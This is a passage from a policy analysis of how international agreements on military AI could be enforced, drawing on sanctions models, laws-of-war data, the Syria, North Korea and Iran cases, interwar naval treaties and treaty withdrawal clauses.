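*The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) adds that imposing sanctions can also hurt a state politically. In its model, a possible violator first decides whether to comply, a powerful state then decides whether to sanction it, and the remaining states support or oppose the sanctions. Suppose that sanctions would hurt the violator more than complying would, and that the powerful state loses 1.5 from the violation and 1 from imposing sanctions. It will impose them if the others support it, but not if they see the sanctions as bullying and make it lose another 1, perhaps by cooperating less with it elsewhere. Opposition from governments that have no direct power over the violator can therefore let the violation go unpunished.

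The powerful state may be able to buy their support. If the others would lose 0.6 by backing the sanctions and 0.3 by opposing them, an offer worth slightly more than 0.3 is enough, and the powerful state can offer up to 0.5. An ally of the violator would ask for much more, because it may benefit from the weapons that the sanctions are meant to remove. Larger agreements are more likely to include such an ally.

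### Guzman's three mechanisms and the replies

In 2005 the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that treaties probably cannot solve problems of this kind among many states. They thought that when a multilateral treaty seems to work, the actual cooperation is between pairs of states. Guzman (2006) replied in *The Promise of International Law* that they had considered only one of the three forces that make states comply.

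Reciprocity means answering a violation by withdrawing the same restraint from the violator. Retaliation means imposing some other penalty, usually at a cost to the state that imposes it. A state that breaks its word also damages its reputation, so other governments will be less willing to make concessions in return for its next promise. Guzman accepts that retaliation by many states at once is unusual. But reciprocity can work in a multilateral treaty if a party can withdraw its restraint from one state without withdrawing it from all. Under World Trade Organization rules, for example, a government that raises tariffs to protect an industry may have to compensate the countries it hurts. If it doesn't, each of them may withdraw trade concessions of roughly equal value.

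Whether a state could punish only the violator of a limit on military AI depends on what the limit covers. Poland could respond to a Russian violation by deploying autonomous drones only along the Russian border. But a state that responded by letting software control its nuclear launches would endanger everyone.

Reputation avoids second-order free-riding because a government loses nothing by lowering its opinion of a violator, and more governments will do so when more of them observe the violation. The model in *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) also shows that this punishment fails when other states already expected the violation. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it would lose up to 5 units by complying, and a state with a poor reputation to comply if it would lose up to 2. If a state with a good reputation cheats to avoid losing 4, it surprises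 the others and its reputation suffers. If it cheats to avoid losing 8, its reputation does not change, because the others expected it to cheat.

Reputation is seriously limited as a way to enforce arms control because it deters cheating least when cheating would bring a decisive military advantage. States also gain little reputation from easy promises, so a state with no autonomous weapons does not become more trusted by renouncing them. According to Thompson, Guzman's 2008 book on the subject recognises that major security interests often outweigh reputation.

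Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that a government deciding whether to cheat may be out of office in two years, leaving the state with the bad reputation. Other states may also expect the next government to behave differently. A bad reputation hurts a state mainly because others then refuse to cooperate with it, which is self-defeating if a treaty needs wide membership. Brewster gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where expelling a violator would release it from the obligations that the other parties want it to keep. Expelling a leading developer from an AI agreement would have the same effect. The threat of expulsion could still deter violations if the expelled state also lost something else it valued, such as access to chips.

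Thompson is more optimistic about sanctions. A state may punish a violation that barely harms it, for fear that others will copy the violator. In the ten-state example, a state would lose another 4.4 a year if the agreement collapsed. If its response made collapse 25 percentage points less likely, it would save an expected 1.1 a year, slightly more than the 1 it would lose by responding. This logic, which theorists call community enforcement, weakens in a large group if each state thinks its own response will make little difference. Thompson points out that a state may also punish a violator to be known for defending the rules and for toughness.

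The parties can also delegate part of the work to an international body. It can clarify the rule, establish the facts and approve the sanctions, which makes other governments less likely to see them as aggression. It may also help spread the expense. When the United States led the campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 with the Security Council's approval, many other countries contributed money and supplies. Delegation makes punishing easier, but a state still has to volunteer to do it, and the international body can refuse its approval.

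### What happened in wars between parties to the same rules

James Morrow's work on the laws of war provides the best statistical evidence on whether treaties help states enforce restraint on each other. The laws of war are also closer than arsenal limits to most proposals for autonomous weapons, because those proposals also concern conduct in war. Morrow (2007) argues in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that enemies learn from ratification which limits a state accepts, and that their ability to respond in kind then enforces those limits.

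Morrow and Hyeran Jo studied the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of opponents and recorded each state's conduct toward its opponent in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and aerial bombing. In each case they scored how serious and frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined these scores into four levels, from full compliance to none. Draft book chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009) give the most detailed results. Of 947 cases with direct evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none.

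The two sides' compliance levels matched in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one step in only 76. After adjusting for the type of government, the balance of power and other influences, Morrow estimated that reciprocity was between 28% and 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when only one or neither had. When both had ratified, a state's compliance fell by about one of the four levels if its enemy went from full compliance to none.

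Joint ratification had a smaller effect on how often states complied. Morrow found that it restrained states most on subjects where ordinary soldiers can easily commit violations, such as the treatment of prisoners. On the four subjects where commanders have more control (chemical weapons, ceasefires, naval warfare and aerial bombing), it seemed to discourage states from starting violations but did not limit violations once they had begun. Both sides complied fully on these four subjects in 57% of cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. Part of that gap probably reflects differences between the subjects, because there was no treaty on aerial bombing to ratify and every bombing case therefore counted as one where neither side had ratified.

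States also tended to retaliate on the same issue as the violation. Morrow found little sign, for example, that they attacked civilians in response to the mistreatment of prisoners. States rarely held back when the other side committed massive violations, and when they did, it was usually because they lacked the means to retaliate. If the same holds for military AI, a breach of one rule need not lead states to abandon the others, but a state that cannot respond in kind may not respond at all.

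Commanders' control mattered about as much as reciprocity. States complied best on chemical weapons, which soldiers can use only if someone issues them, and worst on the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can harm. A ban on a particular autonomous weapon might therefore resemble the chemical weapons rules, since commanders decide whether to field the weapon. A duty to examine each target properly would depend on thousands of individual operators, and a victim could not easily tell whether a violation was due to a careless officer or a deliberate policy.

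Armies can reduce this uncertainty by policing their own troops. In a formal model, *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow, 2009) finds that a government will do so thoroughly if monitoring takes few resources, and not at all if it takes many. With reliable logs, monitoring the people who approve AI-recommended targets could take few resources.

Morrow's results warrant caution. The scores cover whole wars, so they cannot show who violated first or whether the other side was responding. In simpler tables in the same draft, reciprocity is about equally strong when both sides had ratified and when neither had, and weakest when only one had. The stronger effect appears only after statistical adjustments. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book *Order within Anarchy*, Chilton also finds it hard to follow how Morrow tested each hypothesis.

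In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that parties to the Hague and Geneva Conventions did not deliberately kill fewer civilians than other states did, even when both sides had joined. This is compatible with some of Morrow's results, since he found that compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians, but it is strong evidence against assuming that joint ratification protects the people a treaty is about.

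Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so states learn little about a particular enemy from the fact that it has ratified them too. Chilton adds that ratification becomes less informative over time. Research described by Good Authority, a political science website, found slightly more civilian victims as more years passed after ratification. States might learn more from who joins a new agreement on military AI, at least while some still refuse. But Morrow found that ratification changed how democracies behaved and made little difference to other governments. A Chinese or Russian signature might therefore be a weaker signal than a British one, although joint ratification strengthened reciprocity for democracies and non-democracies alike.

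States enforced the multilateral rules on prisoners of war largely through reciprocity between pairs of states. According to Chilton, about 4% of the Western soldiers Germany captured in the Second World War died in its camps, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers. Germany was bound by the 1929 convention on prisoners throughout. The Western powers had ratified the convention and treated their German prisoners humanely, while the Soviet Union had not ratified it. Nazi racial policy also explains much of the difference, so the comparison overstates the effect of reciprocity. Still, the other parties to the convention did little to protect Soviet prisoners.

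The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to respect them "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does. Bryan Peeler argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that governments still invoke reciprocity to explain both their restraint and their lapses. Negotiators on autonomous weapons will face the same conflict. If a rule protects civilians, letting a state suspend it after an enemy's violation would punish civilians rather than the violators, but forbidding this removes the response that has enforced such rules most reliably.

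### Syria, North Korea and Iran

In all three cases, the parties knew enough about the violations to act but disagreed about what to do. The cases show what can happen once deterrence has failed, but they are a poor sample for judging how well threats work because, as Thompson notes, a threat that succeeds leaves no violation to study.

**Syria.** In August 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The United States threatened to attack. The United States and Russia then negotiated a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Several countries paid to ship the chemicals out, and the United States neutralised the most dangerous aboard one of its ships.

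Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons programme. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the government had used sarin again. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members could act without Russia's consent because they decide by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites this suspension as an example of how treaty bodies have handled violations.

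Syria's penalty for using nerve gas was mild. Military force was the only harsher punishment, and only a few states were willing to use it. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck Syria again in 2018 with Britain and France. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

**North Korea.** The IAEA found in 1992 that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. The Security Council did little beyond asking it to cooperate, and the United States negotiated a bilateral deal in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. South Korea and Japan, the states closest to the threat, agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors, even though the United States had negotiated the deal.

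The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test. China voted for them but resisted measures that might have brought down the regime, because it feared a collapse on its border. In 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

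In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) attribute failures like this one largely to unequal stakes. Kim Jong-il believed that his regime's survival depended on the weapons, and no other government cared as much about removing them. Koch and colleagues also observe that American leadership and a bilateral deal did not guarantee compliance or a firm response. Force was a less credible threat than in Syria because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

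Punishment can deter a violation only if a state can avoid it by complying, and in Iran's case one powerful party removed that assurance for all the others. An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, reduced its compliance further as American pressure increased.

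The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an unusual enforcement clause. If a party complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause in August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

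American forces attacked Iran again in February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there the same month. The two rounds of bombing damaged Iran's facilities, but the bombing and the renewed sanctions left the other parties knowing less about its nuclear material than before.

| | Who could act | Who blocked or weakened action | Who bore the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | OPCW members by vote; the United States, Britain and France by force | Russia, by veto | States that removed the chemicals or carried out strikes; Syrian civilians |
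| North Korea | The Security Council; the United States through sanctions and aid | China, by softening sanctions; Russia, later by veto | South Korea and Japan, for the reactors; North Korean civilians |
| Iran | The Security Council; three European states through the 2015 clause; the United States and Israel by force | Russia and China, by rejecting the restored sanctions; the United States, by leaving the deal | Iranian civilians; companies that lost trade; the states that fought |

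A two-thirds vote overcame opposition from Russia at the OPCW, and the reversed veto overcame opposition from Russia and China over Iran, but neither rule could make an unwilling state apply the penalty. Russia and China were important to Iran's economy, so their refusal mattered even after they had failed to block the penalty.

These procedures would probably be harder to use against a leading military AI power. Syria, North Korea and Iran were much weaker than the states that punished them. The United States, China and Russia could veto Security Council sanctions against themselves and would be unlikely to accept a reversed veto in an agreement that bound them. If one of them cheated, the most credible response would probably come from a rival that could deploy the same kind of system, much as in a bilateral agreement.

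Smaller parties could still impose some costs on a major power, but doing so would hurt some of them more than others. If an agreement called for a ban on selling chip-making machines to a violator, the Netherlands would lose far more business than Chile or Kenya. Under the UN Charter, a country that suffers unusual economic harm from carrying out sanctions has a right to consult the Security Council, but no right to compensation. An agreement on military AI could go further and require all parties to pay into a compensation fund, so that each state would have less reason to leave the sanctions to others. However, the parties would have to pay before they knew who the violator would be.

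## Withdrawal, outsiders and the risk of collapse

An agreement can fail even if nobody breaks its rules. A party can leave, an outsider can acquire the capability that the parties have given up, or a rival can arm in a way that the text does not cover. For example, if the agreement limits only weapons that fire on their own, a rival can improve software that recommends targets. The evidence on these failures comes from a simple model and from treaties on ships, missiles and mines. Governments' reasons for leaving those treaties should apply fairly well to military AI, but governments would probably give less warning, because an army can change its software much faster than a navy can build ships.

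### How one departure can lead to others

Suppose an agreement has ten parties, numbered 1 to 10, and party i stays only while at least i − 1 others remain. Party 1 would then stay even if alone, while party 10 would stay only with all nine others. As long as all ten belong, none wants to leave.

Then a new government withdraws party 5 for its own reasons, leaving each remaining party with eight others. Party 10 needs nine, so it leaves. Party 9 needs eight and now has seven, so it leaves too, and parties 8, 7 and 6 follow in turn. The departures stop at party 4, which needs three others and still has them. If party 10 had needed only eight others, no other party would have left after party 5.

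The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar one does not. Some variations on the example show that the spread of the thresholds matters more than their average.

| Number of others that each party needs | Average | Parties left if party 5 leaves | Parties left if parties 4 and 5 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
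| The same, except that party 10 needs 8 | 4.4 | 9 | 3 |
| None for parties 1 to 5; 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the rest | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 for every party | 5.0 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 for every party | 8.0 | 9 | 0 |

The group whose parties need an average of 3.5 others to stay has the lowest average threshold, but it still loses six parties because each departure leaves too few members for the next party to stay. When every party needs five others, the average is higher, but one departure causes no others. Similar thresholds can, however, make parties leave all at once. If every party needs eight others, one departure causes no others, but after a second, all the remaining parties leave.

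All five groups are internally stable before party 5 leaves, since no member wants to leave while the others stay. Checking for internal stability therefore can't show how much damage one unexpected exit would do. Negotiators could in principle look for the party most likely to follow and give it a reason to stay. For example, lowering party 10's threshold by one keeps five parties in. But governments rarely know their own thresholds and have reasons to misstate them.

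In the model, every departure also has the same effect, but real states care who has left. If China left an agreement on military AI, the United States might well follow, even if a hundred other parties stayed.

### The naval treaties between the world wars

The naval limits in force from 1922 to the late 1930s failed in all three ways. They are a useful precedent because they bound several strong rivals at once.

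The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had five parties, but its core was the plan that the United States and Britain put to Japan. Zagare recounts that they proposed to stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years and to scrap many existing ones. Japan wanted seven tons for every ten allowed to each of the other two countries. It accepted six after they let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific.

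The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it. One party's notice would end it for all five, so the others could not continue under the same treaty.

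The treaty did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and navies took advantage of this. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes a new type of heavy cruiser whose design came almost entirely from the treaty's limits. It weighed close to 10,000 tons and carried eight-inch guns, which made it about as powerful as a ship could be without counting as a capital ship.

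A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to close the gap. France and Italy declined to attend, and Japan mostly watched. The United States and Britain agreed that their fleets should be equal but not on what equality meant, since the Americans wanted large cruisers and the British wanted many smaller ones. In 1929 the American and British governments found a formula for comparing large and small cruisers, and Japan joined them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 after winning concessions. The treaty allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

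The contrast between 1927 and 1930 supports Schofield's view that a coalition has to form before it can bring in others. However, the formula may not fully explain that contrast, because both countries had new governments by the summer of 1929 and the Depression soon made savings on warships more attractive.

France and Italy stayed outside the new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the negotiators included an escalator clause. The clause, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party raise its own limit if it considered its security affected by an outsider's new ships, once it had explained why. The other two parties could then make a proportionate increase.

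Suppose Britain had responded to Italian building by raising its heavy cruiser limit by 10%, or 14,680 tons. The United States could then have added 18,000 tons and Japan 10,840, although Italian cruisers threatened neither. The clause kept the balance among the parties, but about two thirds of the extra tonnage could have gone to states that didn't need it.

According to Hall, the 1930 treaty helped Britain and the United States avoid a cruiser race until 1933–34, when a new threat emerged outside the treaty framework. The treaties caused conflict inside Japan. Naval officers and nationalists had resented the lower ratio since 1922, and the 1930 treaty set off a constitutional crisis. The government had to promise the navy more money to get its consent.

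Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito rejected the ratio system and said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None had agreed. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Leaving by the rules brought Japan much less trouble than an open violation probably would have. Its delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval race!" (quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute).

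The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936 that dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the largest permitted guns would fall from 16 inches to 14, but only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed by 1 April 1937. Britain planned to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only power opposed, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan did not agree, and the limit went back to 16 inches for everyone.

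Britain also signed separate agreements with other naval powers. Germany and the Soviet Union would each accept the limits only if the other did, so both signed with Britain on the same day in July 1937. Because Japan was not bound, the Soviet Union insisted on an exemption for its Far Eastern fleet. Britain had to loosen other terms as well, and Hall concludes that these late agreements had no effect on what their signatories built.

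### The escalator clause in use

The 1936 treaty had its own escalator clause. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the treaty's limits, any party could exceed those limits after notifying the other parties and consulting them for three months. The parties used the clause in 1938 because of Japan.

That February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its building plans. According to a chronology at ibiblio, they wrote that without explicit assurances they would have to treat reports of oversized ships as authentic. Japan refused, but Johnson reported to Washington, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, that the Japanese ambassador in London had privately asked what assurances would be enough. The British wanted a statement that Japan was building nothing over the limits, figures for its largest ships and guns, and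 a warning before any change, though they did not expect much to come of it.

The parties had no proof of a Japanese ship over the limit. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" but argued that Japan's secrecy affected American security anyway. France could not confirm the reports either and warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty. Even after the United States formally invoked the clause, France said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*.

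On 30 June 1938 the three governments raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said that for the time being it would build no battleship over 40,000 tons, and hoped other European powers would do the same.

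The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, in late 1937.

The clause worked in a limited sense. The parties responded to an outsider without dissolving the treaty, and they kept a ceiling even though the United States had initially wanted none. But the ceiling rose by 29% and was still far below what Japan was building. Europe was at war fourteen months later. Hall even suggests that we should be grateful that the democracies had not signed binding limits on fleet size while the aggressor states remained free of them. An agreement that holds together despite a dangerous outsider can leave its parties worse off than one that collapses.

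### Two-party treaties and China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, citing Russian violations. Zagare argues that China was the main reason, because the treaty prevented the United States from placing such missiles in Asia to offset China's. The Trump administration was also pushing for a three-way agreement with Russia and China.

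Later events fit this explanation. In 2024 the US Army deployed a launcher in the Philippines for missiles in the range the treaty had banned. But the Russian violation mattered too. In 2014 the Obama administration had accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and NATO supported the American withdrawal. Because both problems were present, it is hard to know whether either alone would have led the United States to withdraw.

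An escalator clause might have let the United States deploy a set number of missiles in Asia and let Russia deploy a matching number. It is doubtful that Russia would have accepted this, since the launchers are mobile and part of Russia is in Asia.

New START ended without either party withdrawing. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not formally agreed to this when the treaty expired.

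China affected this treaty as well. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, while China had a total of about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding more. A limit that seems adequate to American planners when Russia is the only rival may seem too low when China is a second. China had little reason to accept limits while its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The war in Ukraine had also damaged relations between Washington and Moscow, so China's growth was at most part of the reason.

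An American–Chinese limit on armed drones would have the same weakness, because several other countries build them.

### Withdrawals from the mine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines had about 165 parties in early 2025. Russia has never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

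Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations of their withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after the notice, the last on 20 February 2026. Under the convention's terms, Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. Other parties objected that the text does not allow this.

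All five states that withdrew are in one region, and about 160 parties remained. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. No state outside the region had withdrawn by the time Poland's withdrawal took effect, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025.

The five governments left because of one state that had never joined, not because too few others remained, as in the cascade model. The large membership did not reassure them, but their exit also gave Brazil or Kenya little reason to reconsider. It is less clear whether the five influenced one another. The four ministers coordinated, while Finland may have reacted to the same threat independently.

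The survival of the mine ban convention is only moderate evidence that large agreements resist cascades of withdrawals. Most of the remaining parties do not expect an invasion, so the withdrawals hardly tested them. A better test would be whether a party stays after a neighbour across a tense border leaves. The region where countries left the mine ban is an obvious place to expect early problems with an agreement on autonomous weapons.

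### Designing the exit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties and finds that none has a specific test for when the whole agreement has achieved its purpose and should end. Most arms treaties instead set out how a single party can leave.

| Treaty | Term | Notice | Grounds required | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | 2 years | None | Japan's notice ended it for all |
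| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Indefinite since 1995 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2019 |
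| Mine ban (1997) | Unlimited | 6 months, longer in war | A full explanation | Five states, 2025–26 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None; expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, longer in war | Extraordinary events | None |

The usual withdrawal clause lets a state leave if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the clause mostly requires it to give reasons in public. The United States cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea cited American hostility when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't accept that it has left.

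**Notice.** A state that gives notice of withdrawal loses the advantage of surprise. In the two-state arms race, a state gains by arming secretly because its rival holds back for another year. If both start arming on the day the notice expires, that gain disappears. Withdrawing openly is therefore less dangerous to the other parties than cheating. Finke warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it.

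**Suspension.** The Washington treaty let a party suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval defence. The other parties then had to consult each other and could suspend theirs too. A suspended treaty is easier to revive than one a state has left. But parties sometimes suspend a treaty without permission, as Russia did in 2007 with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

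**Fixed terms.** A fixed term is easy to verify and may attract states that fear a permanent commitment. Its weakness is the final year, when a violator has less future cooperation to lose. Suppose that in the two-state example, the parties renew for good with probability q and otherwise arm for good. Complying in the last year is worth 3 now plus a chance q of gaining an extra 1 in every later year. Cheating is worth 4 now and ends that chance. A state complies if

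q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

An agreement needs at least a 25% chance of renewal if the discount factor δ is 0.8, and at least 67% if it is 0.6. Finke also warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand.

### Four months' notice for frontier AI

Finke considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI model, which the NATO countries and China have joined but some less capable countries have not. Finke would have it expire after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

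The four-month figure is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. With four months' notice, the parties could exceed the cap by the time the outsider was ready to reach it.

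This notice period is short compared with those in other treaties, falling at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. Finke notes that the right notice period would change if builders became faster or if the parties could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion.

The calculation assumes that the parties notice the construction immediately. If they took a month to notice it, the notice period could be at most three months. The calculation also leaves out the time the remaining parties need to prepare for the departing state. If they needed six months, no notice period would be both short enough to let a party respond to outsiders and long enough for the others to prepare. An escalator clause could avoid this conflict by letting all the parties raise the cap together without leaving the agreement, though the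 three months of consultation in the 1936 treaty would use up most of the available time.

If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success. That treaty allowed withdrawal, but not before the end of 1936. Even without a clause, the law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the parties might qualify.

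The reasoning would be very different for software that armies have already deployed. A party to a ban on drones that fire without approval could write and test the banned software during the notice period, then install it the day the notice expired. Notice would give the other parties useful warning only if the agreement also restricted slower and more visible preparations, such as field exercises or fitting the software to thousands of drones.

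An escalator clause for military AI would also need a different trigger from the one used in 1938, when three governments acted on reports about shipyards and Japan's refusal to answer questions. Almost no army will describe its targeting software to rivals, so a clause that treated secrecy as evidence would be triggered from the first day. Observed use in combat would be a better trigger, though it would come late.

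Software also makes leaving easier. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the ban and must now replace them, whereas an army that switches off a drone's autonomous mode can keep the code and turn the mode back on. This may make states more willing to join, but their rivals will find the promise less reassuring. After a war, a party that had suspended its obligations could also resume them without scrapping anything. During the war, even a clause that forbids withdrawal may not keep a party bound, as Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban suggests.

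## Bilateral, multilateral and mixed agreements compared

Governments that want to limit military AI can offer every state the same agreement, negotiate a different one with each, or combine the two approaches. An economic model of treaty-making gives the clearest comparison of these options, and its logic fits the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reasonably well. Studies of other treaties add evidence on how institutions change with the number of parties. The model's bargaining logic should apply to military AI fairly well, but the treaty studies are less applicable because many of them concern trade, investment or the environment.

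### One offer to all or a separate deal with each

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, model a founder, such as a great power, that wants other states to join an agreement. Each state joins only if the founder offers an inducement at least as large as the state's compliance cost, which is what it would give up by complying. A uniform offer has to satisfy the state with the highest compliance cost, so every other member gets more than it needed, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the member surplus. Separate deals avoid this surplus, but the founder then bears the transaction costs of negotiating, monitoring and maintaining each one.

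Suppose five states have compliance costs of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9. The state with a cost of 9 might border a hostile army and rely on autonomous drones to hold it off. To get all five on the same terms, the founder has to offer each of them 9, or 45 in total. Separate deals require only 16 in total, so they are better only if they add less than 29 in negotiating costs. If every deal costs the same to negotiate, five bilateral deals add four times that amount compared with a single agreement, so they are better only if each costs less than 7.25 to negotiate.

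The founder can also offer every state a modest treaty and make private deals with those that want more. For example, a treaty offering 3 satisfies the first four states, and the founder can offer the fifth another 6 in a separate deal.

| Design | Inducements | Deals | Total if a deal costs 1 | Total if a deal costs 4 | Total if a deal costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty offering 9 | 45 | 1 | 46 | 49 | 75 |
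| Five separate deals | 16 | 5 | 21 | 36 | 166 |
| Treaty offering 1, plus three separate deals | 16 | 4 | 20 | 32 | 136 |
| Treaty offering 3, plus one separate deal | 21 | 2 | 23 | 29 | 81 |
| Treaty offering 3, without the fifth state | 12 | 1 | 13 | 16 | 42 |

Among the designs that include all five states, a mixed one is cheapest unless a deal costs more than 24. Five separate deals are never the cheapest, because the two states with compliance costs of 1 can share a text without waste.

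When a deal costs 4, leaving out the fifth state saves 13, so the founder should recruit that state only if its membership is worth more than 13. Thompson and Verdier assume that every member is worth the same to the founder. But in arms control, the state that would give up the most is often the one whose weapons most worry the others. A founder that left out China because it asked for too much would save on inducements but lose most of the benefit.

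Bilateral deals also work only if the founder knows each state's compliance cost. Otherwise, all five can claim a cost of 9, and separate deals require the same 45 as a treaty, plus four extra negotiations. A treaty offering 3 avoids this problem because states sort themselves by joining or refusing. Few armies will reveal how much they expect to gain from autonomous weapons, which strengthens the case for a uniform text.

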